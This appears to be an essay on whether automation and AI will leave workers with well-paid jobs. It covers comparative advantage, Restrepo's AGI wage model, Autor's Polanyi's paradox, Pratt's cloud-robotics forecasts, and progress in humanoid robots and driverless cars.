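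Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or mend 10 coats, while a worker can write one report or mend one coat. The machine is faster at both, but each coat it mends means ten fewer reports, while each coat the worker mends means only one fewer, so the worker should mend coats. If machine time costs $50 an hour, the machine can mend a coat for $5, so nobody will pay the worker more than $5 for an hour's mending. If machine time falls to $5 an hour, that limit falls to 50 cents, although the worker's comparative advantage has not changed.

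Whether the worker is poorer depends on what they buy. At the limit, an hour's pay still buys one mended coat or ten reports, because those have become cheaper too. But if food and rent cost $3 for every hour worked, and stay at that price because they depend on scarce land, the worker could live on $5 an hour but not on 50 cents. Comparative advantage can therefore leave people with work that doesn't pay enough to live on.

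Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a September 2015 reply to the historians, uses horses to make the point. A century earlier, someone could have promised in almost the same words that there would be useful work for horses. The number of horses in the United States peaked in the 1910s and then fell sharply, because an extra horse was no longer worth its feed. People had avoided this because every engine and loom needed a human brain to guide it, but the new machines were replacing brains.

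The example of horses also weakens the argument that products not yet imagined will create jobs. The car led to many new products, but none of them created much work for horses. The only reason the historians give for expecting the products of 2050 to need people is that past products did. Ricardo had also used horses as an example, but in his they replace workers. A farmer stops feeding fifty men and feeds horses instead, because the horses yield more.

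The best reply to the comparison of workers to horses is that people, unlike horses, can vote and own property, including shares in the companies that make the machines. This explains how people might live if their labor became nearly worthless, but it does not show that their labor would keep its value.

### Pay when machines can do everything

Economists have now modeled the extreme case in Ricardo's letter. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that computers can do all useful work if they have enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. In the simplest version, output eventually becomes

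Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is computing power, H is all human labor, measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and A is the output from each unit. A worker earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. Pay therefore stays above zero, but labor's share of income, H / (Q + H), shrinks toward nothing as Q grows. When Restrepo lets computers do science as well, A in effect rises over time. His equations then imply that wages keep growing, though more slowly than output.

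Comparative advantage does not prevent this. Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative prices, as the machine does with coats and reports.

Restrepo still concludes that workers as a group would not lose. A group of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before, so in a competitive economy total wages cannot fall below the old level. This is the most serious answer to the horse objection, but Restrepo concedes that it fails if land, energy or another resource is scarce, because the zone would have to compete for it. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise, and that people own the land. But only some people own land, and Equitable Growth had asked about those who own nothing.

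The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that going from here to full automation might not benefit workers. They also fear that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive what their work is worth. Acemoglu and Johnson describe a similar situation in Britain before 1832.

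Other models predict better outcomes for workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's framework to physical tasks, which may need far more computing power than mental ones. It finds that, if so, people could keep physical tasks, and a positive share of income, for a long time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts from the fall in labor's share of American income, from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. It estimates that more automation would reduce the share further but raise average wages, though pay in some sectors could still fall. Neither result rules out Restrepo's end state, since average wages could rise for years before the economy reaches it.

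Mokyr remains confident about jobs. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), he recalled the question in the 2015 paper's title, whether this time is different, and answered "basically: No". He expects a shortage of workers because populations are aging and people work fewer hours over their lives. But an aging country runs short of workers only if machines cannot do the work, which is the point in dispute.

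Mokyr is much less confident about institutions. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025), he said that earlier technologies spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, and that societies "could be in trouble" if change came very quickly. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he asked who would control and regulate AI. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* reports the same priorities in November 2026. The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports the experts' warning in July 2026 that AI could transform economies faster than the Industrial Revolution did. If they are right, the past is a poor guide to whether institutions can adjust in time, which is what worries Mokyr most.

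### What the economists asked of governments

Even after he changed his mind about machinery, Ricardo opposed discouraging it, because capital would move abroad along with all the jobs it supported. The economists of 2015 did not propose holding machines back either. Autor's long-term answer was education, though he saw distribution as the chief problem if machines ever made labor superfluous. Education helps only while skilled workers can still earn a living. If machine time costs $5 an hour, a worker who learns to mend two coats an hour instead of one earns a dollar an hour, still too little to live on.

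Mokyr and colleagues wrote that governments had done little for people displaced by the Industrial Revolution and would have to do more this time. They thought governments might have to supplement some workers' wages through redistribution and provide more basic goods, including food, housing, education and health care. This is in tension with their confidence in comparative advantage, since nobody would need a supplement if useful work always paid enough. But the policy would help even if their forecast turned out to be wrong.

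Ten years later, Mokyr told Marketplace that "there's very little you can do" for the people who lose out, and asked only for more flexible training. Restrepo goes further than the 2015 paper and suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

The historians expected food, clothing and housing to become relatively cheaper, which would make them easier for a government to provide. Machines can make clothes cheaper, but housing also needs land, so it would probably be the hardest of the three to guarantee.

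## What machines could learn to do

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to understand every step of a task before a computer could carry it out. Autor thought this protected many jobs, because people do many things without knowing how they do them, such as breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph, or forming a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. He called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the economist, philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell."

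The paradox also explains why computers could do logic long before they could clear a table. People invented arithmetic and logic to solve formal problems, so the rules were already written down, while seeing and walking evolved without written rules. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that a computer could more easily match an adult at checkers than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Autor counted creativity, judgment and spoken language, along with physical skill, as evolved abilities, and expected all of them to be hard to automate. He described two ways around this difficulty.

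### Simplifying the surroundings

Engineers can change a machine's surroundings so that its task no longer needs tacit skill. Robots install windshields in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position. In 2015 technicians still replaced broken windshields, because the job required more on-the-spot adjustment than any affordable robot could manage. Cars also depend on altered surroundings. Autor cites an estimate that roads, parking lots and similar surfaces cover 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 states, about the area of Ohio.

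The Kiva warehouses worked on the same principle, since the robots only had to move shelves across a level floor while people did the picking. Google's self-driving car also relied on it, though less obviously. Autor compared the car to a train on invisible tracks. It could brake and turn for pedestrians and other cars, but it found its way by comparing what its sensors detected with maps on which people had marked every road, sign and signal. If it met an unexpected detour, or a crossing guard where the map had a traffic light, the human operator had to take over.

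He concluded from these cases that machines were still very limited and that engineers were good at working around the limits. The second conclusion matters more for workers, because a machine in simplified surroundings doesn't have to match the skill of the person it replaces. A job can therefore disappear while Polanyi's paradox remains unsolved. The skill protects the worker only as long as rearranging the workplace costs more than paying the wages.

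### Learning from examples

The other way is machine learning, which Autor explains with the task of recognizing a chair. An engineer working with written rules might start by requiring legs, arms, a seat and a back. But some chairs have no arms or no back, and if the engineer makes those features optional, the program also accepts small tables. Nobody can write down exactly what any schoolchild knows that lets them tell the two apart.

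With machine learning, the engineer never defines a chair. People label the objects in a very large number of pictures, and a training algorithm works out which features make an object more or less likely to be a chair. The resulting statistical model makes a best guess about new pictures, and with good enough training it can recognize chairs in new shapes or materials. It still doesn't supply a definition of a chair, and Autor remarks that programmers can't find out from such programs why they do what they do.

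The results in 2015 were mixed. IBM's Watson had beaten champion players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it gave Toronto as the answer to a question about US cities. Google had needed 16,000 processors to pick out cats in YouTube videos. Autor treated these systems as prototypes because the hardware, software and training data were all improving quickly, and optimistic researchers expected these improvements to be enough. But something is a chair because somebody built it to be sat on, and Autor suspected that a program might never infer that purpose from pictures, however many it had.

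That doubt has not held up well. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* describes the latest robots as using vision language models, which process pictures and text together. Such a model can look at a photograph of a campsite and pick out a log that would do as a seat. Autor may still have been right about pictures alone, since a photograph of an empty chair contains little evidence of what the chair is for. But the newer models also learned from text, and people have written a great deal about sitting. Employers mostly need a model to give the right answer, whether or not it understands sitting.

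### Pratt's explosion

Pratt was more optimistic about machines than Autor, and began from the parts that robots are made of. Schmoller (2015), in *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead*, lists the eight improvements he relied on:

- computing performance
- tools for design and computer-controlled manufacturing
- energy storage
- the power efficiency of electronics
- local wireless communication
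- the scale and speed of the internet
- worldwide data storage
- the world's total computing power

Only the design tools and energy storage have much to do with a robot's body. Pratt expected progress to come mainly from better robot brains and better connections between them.

Two newer technologies were supposed to turn these gradual gains into an explosion. In cloud robotics, robots share what they learn over a network. IEEE's *Cloud robotics* gives the example of a grasp that one robot learns and every other robot of the same type can then use. Deep learning, a kind of machine learning that trains on millions of examples, lets robots generalize from this shared experience. More robots produce more examples, which make the robots more capable, and so more of them sell.

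Robots would also communicate much faster than people. In a passage Kling quotes in *A Robot Cambrian Explosion*, Pratt estimates that people communicate at about 10 bits per second and machines at over a billion. At those rates, a person would need more than three years to pass on what a robot can send in one second. Pratt also expected robots to decide how to act by searching a large store of past experiences for one that matched the present situation, so they would not need separate hand-written instructions for each case.

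Pratt's comparison with the Cambrian explosion depends on vision. One theory is that animals diversified because they evolved eyes, which made them much better at hunting and finding mates. Machines were now learning to see, so robots might diversify too. Writers at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, repeat the comparison and call vision one of the most important causes of the original explosion. Pratt was more careful and presented this explanation as one provocative theory among many. The analogy also fits cloud robotics a little poorly, because a grasp learned by one robot is most useful to others with the same hand, and a great variety of robots would make it harder to share what each one learns.

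Pratt expected robots to catch up with people soon in associative memory, but he considered what he called "generalizable knowledge representation" an unsolved problem. He meant forming an idea of something that stays the same when unimportant details change, and then reasoning from it. A robot with a good associative memory can open a door that resembles one it has opened before, but to work out that a chair wedged under the handle would keep the door shut, it needs to know something about chairs and doors in general. Pratt was also cautious about dates. In a passage that Discover quotes, he wrote that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict".

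### Eggs, birds, paragraphs and hypotheses

Machines can now do three of Autor's four examples of tacit skill, at least in some form. Merlin, a free phone app from Cornell University's bird laboratory, identifies birds from a photograph or a recording of their song. A birdwatcher can identify a bird from less, such as a shape crossing a gap in the trees, so the app does not quite match Autor's example of recognizing a species from a glimpse. A chatbot can write a persuasive paragraph on almost any subject in seconds.

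The most surprising success was in generating hypotheses. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system built to propose research ideas, was given the question of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It generated the explanation that a team at Imperial College London had found in the laboratory but not yet published. An earlier paper by the team had given the system part of the answer, though scientists usually build on earlier work too.

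Food factories have had machines that break eggs by the thousand for decades. These machines work because the factory controls their environment and every egg arrives in an identical holder. They don't have the skill of a cook who takes an egg from a carton in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots can learn this kind of skill from human demonstrations, but current methods often require hundreds or thousands of them for each task, according to Kamil Dreczkowski, Pietro Vitiello and Edward Johns, whose work RoboPapers presents.

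Their own method divides a task into lining up with an object and then handling it, and retrieves suitable movements from earlier demonstrations. This is close to the memory search that Pratt described in 2015. They tested their ideas in 3,450 trials on real robots, so Pratt's approach was at least worth pursuing. But reaching this point took a decade of work, and the method addresses handling objects, which is only part of what a cook or a cleaner does.

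Of the skills that Autor expected to resist automation, language, creativity and much of what he called judgment turned out to be far easier for machines than handling objects. The supply of examples explains this better than the skills' evolutionary origin does, since speech evolved too. People had filled the internet with text and pictures before anyone trained a large model on them, but they had not recorded what their fingers do when they crack an egg. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise predicts that machines will take over physical tasks after mental ones.

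### Robots and driverless cars

The shortage of examples, which language models never faced, also explains why Pratt's cycle has been slow to start. Robots learn from the experience of other robots, so when there are few capable robots, there is little experience to share.

Pratt now runs the Toyota Research Institute, and in April 2026 IEEE Spectrum asked him what was holding humanoid robots back. According to the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, he said that humanoids are advancing because their AI is improving, but that a lack of real reasoning, limited data and cycles of hype still stand in the way of useful deployment on a large scale. He had told the journalist Steve LeVine that AI might let humanoids do tasks nobody had explicitly taught them, but that they still had to learn to combine separate skills in new situations, according to the institute's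 *Behind the Threat to Tesla's Optimus Robot From Toyota and Boston Dynamics*. Combining skills in this way is a narrower version of the problem he called unsolved in 2015.

Public demonstrations are a poor guide to robots' progress on everyday tasks. Humanoid robots finished a half marathon in Beijing in April 2026 (Powrie, 2026, *How AI is transforming human robots*), and dozens of Unitree's G1 robots performed kung fu together on Chinese television. Intelligence Age's *Inside the Robot Mind* explains that the kung fu moves began as recordings of human experts, and that the show mostly displayed the controller that moves the body, the part that involves the least thought. A robot that can perform these moves may still be unable to load a dishwasher.

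Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, points out in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* that the robots people use in large numbers do specific jobs in specific places, like the arms on production lines and the pallet movers in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon has also introduced robots that pick some items by themselves, so people no longer do all the picking as they did in the Kiva system, but the robots still rely heavily on simplified surroundings. Brooks expects a period of disappointment after the excitement about humanoids.

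Boston Dynamics may soon provide a better test. Pearl (2026) reports in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* that the company expects to start mass-producing humanoids, and that its owner, Hyundai, intends to use them for industrial work. If Pratt was right about shared experience, robots like these should improve faster as their numbers grow. Robots will probably take longer to reach homes than factories, because no two homes are alike. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine general-purpose robots fetching coffee and making beds in care homes in 2036.

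Driverless cars have advanced further than household robots. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying passengers in several American cities. Its cars handle far more unexpected situations than the one Autor described. They still rely on detailed maps, which are a version of the invisible tracks, and remote staff can advise a car when its software can't determine what to do.

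The cars also suggest how long such changes take. Pratt hoped his contest would do for robots what DARPA's earlier contests had done for driverless cars, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Climateer Invest (2026) reproduces. Thirteen years passed between the last of those car contests, in 2007, and the public service in Phoenix. Pratt's contest ended in 2015, so it is too early to conclude that he was wrong about robots.

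### Taylor's link between Autor and Pratt

On Conversable Economist, Taylor suggests that the new artisans will do the work that robots lack the general understanding to do. This is a neat idea, and neither Autor nor Pratt had made the connection. But his forecast about jobs depends on a technical limit, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it as robots gain that understanding.

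This limit now applies much less to work with words and pictures. Some of the marketing jobs on Autor's list consist largely of such work, and their need for general understanding no longer protects them as Taylor supposed. Electricians and phlebotomists are better protected, mainly because robots are still clumsy in unfamiliar places. A chatbot can already explain how to wire a junction box, but it can't crawl under the floor to do the wiring. Pratt expected robots to get good at recognizing their surroundings and acting in them before they acquired general understanding, and Taylor built on that prediction. For much of the work on Autor's list, the order has been closer to the reverse.

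Even a lasting limit on what machines can do may not protect anyone's job. Waymo's cars can operate without drivers, despite lacking a general understanding of the world, because they have good maps, a restricted area and someone to call for help.

Autor now puts more emphasis on whether a machine takes over the expert or the inexpert tasks of an occupation (Autor and Thompson, *Beyond Job Displacement*, 2026). If software did the technical part of a radiology technician's job, more people could do the rest, and pay would probably fall even if hospitals hired more technicians. If it did only the paperwork, the remaining job would demand more expertise, and those who had it could earn more. This distinction is more useful than Taylor's test because it doesn't require guessing what machines will never learn.

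### When customers want a person

People might also keep their jobs because customers prefer human work. Pratt raised this possibility in 2015, though Taylor did not mention it. Pratt feared that robots would make the whole economy resemble the music business, with "superstar wages" for a few performers and low incomes for everyone else, but he also noticed that people pay more for a concert ticket than for a recording, and more for handmade goods than for factory ones. According to Discover, he suggested two other solutions. Everyone could own a robot and live on what it earns, if someone first worked out how to distribute the robots. People could also sell information about their preferences, which Siegel (2015) notes in *Gill Pratt* that they currently give to advertisers for free. This seems the weakest of his ideas, because advertisers have little reason to pay for the preferences of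 people with no money to spend.

The preference for human work has attracted more serious attention since. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that people who grow richer do not just want more of the goods that machines can copy, so demand for human labor could survive even if machines could make everything people now produce. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers a simple case of how this might work. People get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from human labor, L, according to

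u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Each extra unit of K or L adds less satisfaction than the one before. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to buyers. Labor then receives about 9 percent of all spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. By that point people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want, so they spend nearly all their money on other people's labor.

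The result depends on two assumptions: people get tired of machine-made goods, and machines cannot supply what people want from a person. Autor's paper gives a reason to doubt the first. He did not think people in rich countries were anywhere near having enough, and observed that they spend much of their leisure shopping, traveling and eating out. Forethought expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero in the end, whatever happens to wages in absolute terms. It adds that the share could stay up because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums, as in Pratt's example of the music business, while the wages of typical workers, such as phlebotomists, shrink relative to the economy.
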